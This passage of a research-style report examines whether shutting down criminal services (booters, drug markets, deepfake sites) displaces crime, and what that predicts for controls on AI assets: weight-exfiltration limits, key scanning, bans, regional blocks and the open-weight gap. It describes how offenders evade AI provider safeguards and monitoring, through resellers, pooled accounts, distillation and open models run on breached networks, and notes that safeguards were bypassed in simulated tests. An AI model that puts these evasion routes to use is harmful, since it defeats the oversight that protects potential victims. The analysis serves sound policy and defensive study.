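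The explanation is plausible, but someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find a gap in coverage to account for it, a weakness that Smith and others also found in CRAVED. Before the control begins, an analyst trying to predict displacement would have to list every way of profiting from the target and say which ones the control would leave open.

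## Results of shutting down online criminal services

A thief can sell a locked iPhone for parts, but someone who sells a criminal service online has nothing left to sell once the service stops. The seller needs servers, a web address, a way to take payment, somewhere to advertise and a reputation for delivering. Other companies supply most of these and can withdraw them. Customers lose little more than their unused credit and can open an account with a competitor in any country within minutes, so distance, which limits burglars, hardly matters. Resellers of stolen AI access have much the same needs, so the results of closing other online services are probably a better guide to them than the results for phones or cars.

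The best-measured case is the sale of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with so much traffic that it can't respond to anyone else. Websites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Most customers want to knock opponents out of online games, though teenagers have also used booters to disrupt online school exams. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes and is too weak to take down a large website. Running a booter is illegal in most countries, but the operators say they only help people test their own servers, and many customers think using one is legal.

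### Five dips in the number of attacks

Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers in the victim's name, and the servers then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy servers that look suitable for this but pass no attack on, and they log the address of each intended victim. In 2019 Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of these records to look for the effects of police action. They fitted a model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. In outline:

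expected attacks = exp(a + b × week + month effect + Easter effect + c × (1 during a disruption, 0 otherwise))

Here b is the trend, growth of about 1 percent a week. The month and Easter effects allow for seasonal changes, since attacks rise in school holidays. The coefficient c, which measures the disruption, was −0.393 for the FBI's action in December 2018. Since exp(−0.393) is 0.675, there were about a third fewer attacks than the model predicted.

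Collier and colleagues found five dips that were statistically significant worldwide. The last column multiplies the size of the dip by its length.

| Event near the start of the dip | Fall in attacks | Duration | Missing attacks, in normal weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
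| Police close the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The researchers identified the dips first and then looked for events that could explain them. More than a dozen arrests, sentences and closures took place in those three years, so a dip would often have fallen near one by chance. The breakdown by country is some evidence against coincidence. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, where an operator has little reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

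### Arrests, closures and adverts

Arrests alone achieved little. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) identified 45 arrests in five campaigns for a follow-up study, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect on the number of attacks. They also interviewed nine booter operators and read chat channels used by customers. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt safe, small operators and customers thought they were too unimportant to pursue, and operators assumed that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they would avoid. This fits Clarke and Cornish's view that offenders pay little attention to distant punishment.

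Publicity about sentences had no consistent effect either. The largest dip in the table began around the Mirai sentencing, but Collier and colleagues suspect that big booters were temporarily closed then for unrelated reasons. They saw no discussion of sentences in the chat channels.

Webstresser was the most widely used booter when police closed it, but the market recovered within a few weeks and looked much the same as before. Its customers could find another booter with a Google search.

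HackForums is a large discussion site for amateur hackers. The section it closed had been the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them. According to Collier and colleagues, the owner closed it after a phone call from an FBI agent. Nobody seized a booter that day, but every operator who sold through the forum lost their advertising there at once. A replacement forum attracted fewer than 800 members before it closed in 2018. The arrest of vDOS's alleged operators seven weeks earlier may also have contributed to the dip.

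In December 2018 the FBI took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest, in an action that led to three arrests. Attack numbers did not start growing again until March 2019, when one of the closed sites came back under a similar name. By then the surviving large booter had about 60 percent of the market. These figures may miss some displacement, because the decoy servers record only attacks that bounce off other machines. From March the booters' own published totals kept rising while the decoy count stayed flat, and the researchers think operators were switching to a method the decoys cannot detect.

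Advertising was the cheapest measure. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues scaled attacks on each country to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of the trend. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, it fell to −0.1 for Britain and rose to 6.8 for the United States. Comparing the two countries gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but a British court also sentenced a teenager over vDOS in December 2017, which may also have affected the British trend. Attacks on Britain began to grow again after the adverts ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe have had mixed results.

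Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked because newcomers believed booters were more or less legal, so a warning removed their excuse. Established customers would have learned less from the adverts. If they are right, most of the growth in attacks came from new customers.

### The takedowns of December 2022 and May 2023

In December 2022, the FBI, the National Crime Agency and the Dutch police ran a wider version of the 2018 operation, seizing 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then active. They seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police with the operation and hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which makes their modest conclusions more believable.

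Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Nineteen of the 25 changed only the ending of their web address. All 11 booters that police seized in May came back, typically in less than two days.

The replacement sites had far less traffic than the seized ones. Before December the seized sites had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day between them, and two weeks later their replacements had about 5,000. The replacements that opened after May attracted hardly anyone.

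The number of attacks fell by less. Vu and colleagues used data from the Cambridge decoys, a second set called AmpPot, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the totals that booters publish. Their model was like the one from 2019, and the middle column below shows its coefficients converted into percentages. The last column does the same for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

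| Source | Change, December 2022 | Change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout, the type of attack most associated with booters | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9%, not significant |

All four falls in December 2022 were statistically significant. However, two of the sources show a similar dip in December 2021, when there was no police action, so the holiday may explain much of the 2022 fall. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimates are an upper limit. AmpPot, which shows no fall in 2021, provides the best evidence that the takedown had an effect.

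The effect lasted at most about six weeks. Attacks then returned to their earlier level, and the Cambridge decoys recorded more attacks than before. None of the sources shows a significant change after the May 2023 takedown.

One reason for the recovery is that two major booters, which together accounted for more than half of the attacks in the published totals, survived both operations. New small booters also opened. Many visitors to the seized sites already knew of other booters, since a quarter of the IP addresses that Vu and colleagues recorded were used to visit more than one seized booter.

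### Casual and committed customers

Visits to the known booters stayed low while attacks recovered. Customers may have moved to booters that the researchers were not tracking. Or the people who stopped visiting may never have launched many attacks, with a small number of heavy users launching most of them. One customer's software kept sending orders to a seized booter for weeks, at one point about 500 a day, apparently without anyone noticing that the site was gone. A few customers like this could keep the attack count up while thousands of teenagers lost interest.

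Most visitors seem to have been amateurs. Only about 2 percent of visits came through a service that hides the user's IP address, and none came through Tor, the network people use to reach the dark web.

The National Crime Agency had targeted these customers with fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. The fakes had 7,001 visits in two months and were mostly inactive about a week after their busiest day. They also gave people a reason to distrust unfamiliar booters. One HackForums user advised others to stay away from such sites because the agency was setting traps. Five years earlier, posters had mostly talked about how little British police could do. After the takedowns, more of them expected arrests, though there were few such posts.

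Several operators gave their customers extra days to make up for the interruption. Two quit openly. One of them had told his channel that the income was risky and that more police action was coming. Other operators left quietly. Messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months.

### Drug markets and payments

Police have also closed dark web markets, where dealers sell illegal drugs for cryptocurrency. In 2014, Operation Onymous closed several at once. Research by David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, which Collier and colleagues summarise, found that for about two months there were fewer active dealers and, to a smaller extent, less buying. The operation had no lasting effect on the trade.

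Drug buyers and dealers may be harder to discourage than booter users. They already know that the trade is illegal, so a warning gives them no new information. Isak Ladegaard found that drug markets took in more money after well-publicised sentences, perhaps because the news reports advertised the markets.

Police took advantage of displacement in 2017. After they seized AlphaBay, many of its customers moved to a rival market, Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly running to gather intelligence. Anyone who moves to a new market now has to consider that the police may be running it. The booter operation borrowed this idea but used its fake sites to warn visitors.

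Other closures have had similar results. The ransomware group LockBit was back a week after an international operation against it, and activity moved to other sites when a major deepfake site closed, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026).

Closing an operator's payment account disrupts customers more than taking down his web address. He can buy another address and send everyone the link, but without the account, each customer has to learn another way to pay. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and many booters turned to cryptocurrency. At vDOS, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid through PayPal moved to Bitcoin. This loss of customers is much larger than any fall in attacks in the tables above, but the figure covers only one booter. The other 89 percent may have gone to a booter that still took PayPal, and vDOS probably remained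 profitable.

A payment company can disrupt a criminal service by closing its accounts only while the service depends on that company. Closing accounts does less now that many booters (DDoS-for-hire services) take cryptocurrency, although the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* lists PayPal among the companies that helped with an operation in April 2026. As part of the same campaign, Europol has posted warnings on the blockchains, or public payment records, that booter customers use (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026).

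### Repeated takedowns and shared suppliers

The May 2023 takedown failed, but it was a poor test of whether repeated takedowns work. Police seized 11 booters, compared with 48 in December, and nine of the 11 had already come back once, so their operators were unusually persistent. They were also better prepared, as the typical time between registering a new address and reopening fell from eight hours to two. Operators had also begun to move out of reach, with the share of seized addresses registered in the United States falling from 88 percent in December to 69 percent in May.

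Police have continued to act against booter services, and some of the same people keep reappearing. Several of the four booter administrators arrested in Poland in 2025 had run sites that the United States had seized earlier, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. In April 2026 the authorities seized more than 50 web addresses and identified about 75,000 users. In September they took over NightmareStresser, which had lost another address in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). The United States has seized more than 100 addresses in eight years but charged only 12 people. Vu and colleagues' attack records end in June 2023, so they cannot show whether the later operations had more effect.

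Closing the suppliers that many sites share may be more efficient. Webstresser sold attack capacity to smaller booters, which resold it at a higher price, and several of them disappeared when it closed. This could explain why one closure caused a measurable dip. Reselling was still common in 2022, and it was concentrated, with ten booters receiving 97 percent of the automated orders that reached the seized addresses. These orders fell by about 80 percent in the week after the takedown.

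But a supplier has competitors too, and the Webstresser dip lasted only three weeks. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026), a study of Telegram adverts for hosting that ignores complaints, also suggests that a seller whose main product is shut down may still be able to supply related ones. The study counted adverts and did not measure the effects of any takedown.

HackForums is perhaps the best example of a shared supplier, because it supplied customers. Servers and web addresses are easy to replace, but a site that thousands of potential buyers already visit takes years to build. Newcomers also find booters through search engines. After the National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests in 2024, booters almost vanished from Google's results, though nobody has separated the effect of this on attacks from the effects of other police work.

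### Whether recovery means failure

*Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the 2025 results on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that a short interruption has value even if the number of attacks is back to normal after six weeks. This is especially true at Christmas and in school holidays, when attacks are most common. Operators lose time and money, and customers become less willing to trust them. The summary adds that it would also be a success if booters stopped being a casual tool for teenagers and became a niche service for committed criminals.

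The argument about short interruptions is sound. If the FBI's action in December 2018 caused the whole dip, it prevented about three weeks' worth of attacks, and later growth does not undo that. Whether the action was worthwhile depends on how much police time it took, which the studies do not report. The adverts are easier to justify, since they cost a few thousand pounds and the number of British attacks stopped growing for about six months.

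The claim about casual users is harder to check. Fewer visits, quieter chat channels and more fear of arrest suggest that some of them left. Police officers worry that booters introduce young people to more serious crime, so keeping teenagers out could prevent offences that these counts do not include. However, victims are no better off if fewer people launch the same number of attacks. The loss of casual users would reduce harm directly only if they had been launching a substantial share of the attacks, and the quick recovery in 2023 suggests that they had not, or that others soon replaced them. To settle this, researchers would need to count how many different customers order attacks each week, before and after a takedown. The order databases that police have seized could show this for the periods before each closure.

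## Controls on AI assets and what followed them

Resellers of stolen AI access rely on the same kinds of suppliers as booters, and also on the AI providers, whose computers answer every request. A provider can therefore change the target without waiting for the police, as Apple did with the iPhone. The table lists the main controls in use or under discussion in 2026. The last four rows concern AI as a crime facilitator, so they mostly use the criteria for tools.

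| Control | What it changes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Removable | Anthropic |
| Two people must approve access to weights | Available | Anthropic |
| Searches for exposed keys | Available | GitHub |
| Quick cancellation of keys, spending limits | Valuable, disposable | API providers |
| Weights that run only on approved hardware | Valuable, disposable | Mostly a proposal |
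| Identity checks | Concealable | OpenAI |
| Monitoring and shared threat reports | Concealable | Google, Anthropic |
| Filters, and checks on fine-tuning data | Usefulness | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Vetted access to cyber abilities | Usefulness to strangers | OpenAI |
| Account bans | Whether the provider can withdraw it | Google, Anthropic |
| Regional blocks | Available | OpenAI, Anthropic |

### Slowing a copy down

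When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes this as one of more than 100 security controls. Weights files are so large that copying one under this limit takes a long time, and unusual traffic can alert security staff before the copy finishes.

The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer speed. Copying one terabyte takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second and 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second.

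| Size of the weights | 100 MB a second | 10 MB a second | 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 gigabytes (70 billion weights) | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours | 1.6 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.6 days |
| 2 terabytes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the copy before it finishes. A few extra days would seriously hinder some thieves, such as the criminals Anthropic describes who went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. Others are more patient. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a group linked to Iran that kept its access to a victim for over two years and took nearly a terabyte. That averages about 16 kilobytes a second, roughly a sixtieth of the slowest speed in the table, so a speed limit adds little against such a group unless the developer also finds the intruder.

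Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expects to lower them until a thief would find it very hard to finish a copy unnoticed. The controls mainly target skilled attackers who do not work for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the company meets even this standard. It quotes Anthropic's policy, which covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders but excludes insiders working for a state.

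### Access, keys and hardware

Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to the weights, which makes the second person a guardian. This should work best against a lone employee seeking attention or revenge, since he would have to persuade a colleague first.

API keys are harder to protect this way because every customer has one. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, searches the code its users publish for strings that look like keys and alerts the companies that issued them. Thieves run similar searches. Anthropic found a French-speaking criminal who had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and passwords. GitHub's searches do not cover keys that developers leave inside apps.

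Cancelling a stolen key quickly makes it worth less to a thief and harder to sell, because a buyer cannot count on it working the next day. A spending limit, which Anthropic and other providers let customers set, also makes a key worth less by capping what a thief can use before anyone notices. Neither control helps much if the owner is slow to react. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

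For weights, the nearest equivalent to cancelling an API key would be to encrypt the file so that it runs only on approved chips. RAND recommended work in this direction in 2024. A thief who copied such a file would gain less than one who stole a locked iPhone, which can still be sold for parts. Such encryption still seems to be more a research aim than standard practice for frontier models.

### Finding out who the customer is

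In 2025, OpenAI began asking some organisations for a government identity document before giving them API access to its most advanced models. An identity check makes an offender easier to trace and each replacement account more expensive.

Providers also look for misuse in the requests themselves. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google watches for customers who try to copy Gemini and responds with measures that can make the copied answers less useful for training. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This sharing is meant to stop an offender from starting again with another provider, so it increases coverage.

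Other controls make the model less useful for a crime. Anthropic runs filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It states that these filters do not aim to prevent other kinds of misuse, so they would not block fraud. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in 2023, it said it would pass customers' training data through its moderation system. In 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fuller use of its models' cyber abilities after checking their identity.

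Regional blocks are the least selective of these controls. OpenAI cut off API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic, which did not sell Claude in China, extended its rules to companies anywhere that are mostly owned by firms from countries it does not serve.

Companies readily describe their controls on AI assets but seldom publish figures on misuse before and after introducing them. The best measurements are for two related problems, fake sexual images and break-ins to cloud accounts.

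### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites a November 2023 count of 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes closed for good, and its owners blamed a service provider that had stopped working with them.

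Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro measured what followed in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025: the message board 4chan and two sex forums that they call Website A and Website B. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of ordinary pornography sections on the same site:

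expected posts = w1 × (posts in section 1) + w2 × (posts in section 2) + ...

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro chose them so that the mix followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the House vote. The estimated effect is the gap between actual and expected posts after the vote.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the study repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the events had affected it, then ranked all the sections by how much the fit worsened after the vote. On Website A, the deepfake section ranked first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

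| Site and section | Extra posts a week | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

None of the sections shows a significant fall. With only ten sections to compare, the 4chan result could not have reached a p-value below 0.1. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images of someone, often the poster's girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

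This before-and-after comparison is fairly careful, but it is better evidence against suppression than for displacement. The rise on Website A began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around the time of a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the comparison there starts while the board was still recovering. Users of Website B choose their own labels, and some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" without changing what they posted.

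The increase also looks too large to have come mostly from people who moved from MrDeepfakes, which had 1,880 contributors in its recorded history. Website A alone gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or roughly 2,560 over the 23 weeks. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could count someone twice if that person stopped contributing for two months and came back, and some new posters may have only watched videos on MrDeepfakes. But easier image generators were probably drawing in people who had never used the site. The net effect of the closure is unknown because nobody subtracted the posts that MrDeepfakes would have had if it had stayed open.

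The law also did not require websites to remove images on request until May 2026, after the data end, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on the sites they studied. Their result therefore concerns a closure and the announcement of a law, and provides little evidence about enforcement.

MrDeepfakes had benefited from an earlier ban. According to NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community*, it opened in February 2018, just over a week after Reddit removed its main deepfake forum. The programs that make deepfake images also survived the site's closure in 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that the main address of one of them, Clothoff, received 1.98 million visits in October 2025.

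### Did intruders change their method?

Many thieves reach AI models through stolen cloud accounts, so how intruders get into those accounts matters too. Google Cloud found that the share of intruders who first got into its customers' systems through weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 27.2 percent in the second. The share who exploited flaws in customers' software rose from 2.9 to 44.5 percent. Google thinks its stricter default settings may have blocked the easier ways in, which would make this a displacement of method.

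The percentages do not establish that credential break-ins fell. If software break-ins are left out, weak credentials accounted for 48.5 percent of the rest in the first half of the year and 49 percent in the second. The figures would look much the same if credential break-ins had stayed level while software attacks surged. A surge is plausible because intruders were exploiting a serious flaw in popular web software within about 48 hours of its disclosure. The first-half sample may also have been small, since its percentages fit a total of only 34 incidents, one of them a software break-in.

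Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, found no such pattern in its cases from several cloud companies. In the second half of 2025, attackers got in through software flaws in 2 percent of those cases, while identity problems, such as stolen logins, played a part in 83 percent. The Google Cloud comparison uses measured data, but it cannot separate displacement from growth.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

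Civitai is a site for sharing image-generating models, including small add-ons that let a model draw a particular face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, or 15 percent, copied the likeness of a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 15 million downloads of such models. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

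In May 2025 Civitai banned AI models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of users then organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, helped by the short period Civitai had allowed before the deletions. The reporter found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. The share could be higher, because he could find only the copies that the group had listed.

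The ban did raise the effort for newcomers, because searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name does not turn up these copies, whereas anyone could browse the models on Civitai. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* points out that the ban did nothing about models people had already downloaded. The re-uploading is well documented and counted, but nobody measured how many people made such images before and after the ban, so the evidence about displacement is anecdotal.

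The advance notice probably mattered, because announcing a deletion gives a file-sharing site's users time to copy everything they want to keep. By contrast, a bank loses little by announcing a new card design, because criminals cannot stockpile the old cards' future value.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against resellers

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people who had been selling access to its Azure OpenAI service, through which companies use OpenAI's models. They had used publicly exposed credentials to get into customers' accounts, then sold the access with instructions for making banned content, including sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

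Members of the group immediately began speculating in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to those lawyers to blame others in the operation. In one message, the sender described a service with more than 3,500 users and claimed it ran on stolen keys. Microsoft called the group's reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent.

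Microsoft was reporting on the success of its own action. The messages show alarm and mistrust, like those on HackForums after the police set up fake booters, but they do not show how much stolen access the group sold before or afterwards, and Microsoft gave no figures for either. Other services were selling access through stolen keys in 2026, though no one has linked them to this group. A defendant in Iran has about as little to fear from an American civil court as a Russian booter operator has from extradition.

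### Bans, regional blocks and copying

Account bans are the control that providers use most often, and some groups plan for losing accounts. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes one group linked to China that tried to automate sign-ups, and another that pooled accounts with several providers, which makes losing one account matter less. These are one company's observations about two groups. Google does not say how many banned users gave up, and it would have trouble finding out, because activity on the old account ends whether the user has stopped or returned under another name.

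Prices may eventually provide more evidence about the effect of controls. Google reports that the average black-market price of login details for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Bans and identity checks could have raised the price by making working accounts scarcer, in which case offenders could afford fewer of them. The price could also have risen because more people wanted the accounts, or because the accounts gave access to better models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how many accounts the sellers sold.

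Regional blocks did not stop Chinese developers from collecting answers. Claude was not on sale in China, but the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 reached it through false accounts and resellers. This fits the record on other products, because the developers had a strong motive and the resellers offered a close substitute for a direct account. But the reports are also a company's observations and cannot show how much copying would have occurred without the blocks. The larger total in September could also reflect better detection. Some small customers in blocked countries presumably settled for a Chinese model, and no company would have a record of them.

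Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract Gemini's hidden reasoning. Google says it recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning, but does not say whether the same people tried again. The only sign that such defences slowed a developer is an anecdote, though an important one if true. Anonymous sources told Reuters in November that Moonshot and Z.AI had been delayed.

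Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that was a case of distillation. Anthropic notes that these models have extra safeguards against cyber misuse, so offenders may have settled for weaker ones. But the cases are limited evidence for this, because Fable 5 went on public sale only in July, which left little time for misuse, and Anthropic presents its cases as notable examples, not as a full count.

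### Theft and open models outside the providers' reach

In 2025, Google's analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups they track. Thieves did steal less guarded models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which thieves took proprietary models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One healthcare company lost drug research and a model to a group that threatened to publish both unless the company paid.

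Thieves who demand a ransom for stolen weights don't need to find a buyer, and few exist. But these cases are weak evidence of displacement from the frontier developers, because extortion gangs were already copying whatever they found on company networks, and some of those networks now contain models.

The clearest candidate for displacement to another tool involves UNC6508, Google's name for a suspected Chinese espionage group. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, September 2026) reported that Google suspected the group of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. The group had targeted North American medical, academic and military research since 2023, and some victims had not noticed it for more than a year.

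Running the model there kept the group's requests away from commercial providers' monitoring, and the victims paid for the computing. Either advantage could have been the reason. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as saying that the group was also researching how to run open models locally. In a separate case in April, an attacker used an exposed access token to rent powerful chips at a victim's expense, which suggests that free computing is attractive in itself.

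Google has not said that UNC6508 used a commercial model first and left because of a ban. Google observed the group using a substitute, but any link to a control is a guess. Use of the substitute does change who can act as guardian, since the first person able to notice it may be whoever checks the victim's cloud bill.

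## What the crime evidence predicts for AI controls

As with UNC6508, it is seldom clear whether an AI control caused the behaviour that followed it. For now, the record on phones, cars, bank cards and booters is most useful as a source of predictions that someone can write down in advance and check later. The argument behind them has four steps:

1. Whether a blocked offender moves or stops depends on how much he wants to go on, how well he knows the alternatives and whether a good substitute exists.
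2. Controls that cover most of the equivalent targets or tools prevent more crime than they move.
3. People who misuse AI differ in how determined they are, what they know and which substitutes would serve them.
4. The same control should therefore stop some of them and displace the rest.

Criminologists developed the first two steps mainly by studying places that offenders had to travel to, so it is unclear how well they apply to software.

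### From streets to software

The product cases only roughly support the three factors in the first step, and people become familiar with new software faster than with a new place. A burglar needs time to learn a new area, but someone banned from one chatbot can type the same request into another a minute later. The average displacement rates from street crime are therefore a poor guide to displacement in AI misuse.

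The banned user still needs a new account and a way to pay, cannot tell whether an unknown seller is honest, and may get worse answers. Small obstacles can matter online. For example, few of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin.

Wide coverage is harder to keep for AI models than it was for cars, because old open-weight models can be copied freely and do not wear out as unprotected cars did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model that proves hazardous, but not the downloaded copies of an open one. Once an open model can do something, controls on closed models permanently cover only part of the access to that ability.

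Coverage also depends on the crime, because any tool that can do the job counts as equivalent. A model from 2024 can write a passable phishing email, so filters on every closed model in 2026 would cover only a small share of the tools a phisher could use. Few models can find unknown flaws in a web browser, and for some months after such an ability appears, the models that have it may all be closed. The second step of the argument therefore applies best, and only temporarily, to the newest abilities.

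There is better evidence that offenders differ. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing separates instrumental offenders, who want money and tend to look for another source of it, from expressive offenders, who act on emotion and are less likely to carry on once the situation changes. A professional fraudster is instrumental, while someone who wants a humiliating picture of a former girlfriend is expressive. But the requests on 4chan show that an expressive offender can keep going with little effort if a stranger will make the picture for him.

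### The open-weight gap

For crimes that need a strong model, the main substitute outside the providers' control is the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since scored 368.

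The wait for an open model as good as Fable 5.1 was 64 days, ending when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The current gap of 93 days includes the 29 days since then, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The wait varies a good deal. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor released in June. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months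 of 2025.

These estimates depend on the tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, so the gap it measured was smaller for hacking than for general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

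A control at one company therefore only delays a determined user, sometimes only briefly. He can try another provider or a reseller on the day he is banned. If they all turned him away, he could still get much the same ability when an open model caught up, after two to ten months on these figures. He would then need the hardware to run it, or a company willing to run it for him.

A delay is most useful if potential victims can protect themselves in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks by itself, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September these Anthropic researchers had described GLM-5.3 as another model that could build such attacks, and simple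 techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but finding those flaws was a real benefit of the head start.

Even software makers can fail to get fixes to users before attackers are able to exploit the flaws. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* describes an October test of Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A delay helps even less against fraud or fake sexual images, because there is no flaw to patch. Its benefit is mostly limited to the crimes it prevents while it lasts.

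Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is no longer possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users. This is probably true of determined attackers, but it does not follow for people who would never bother to set up an open model.

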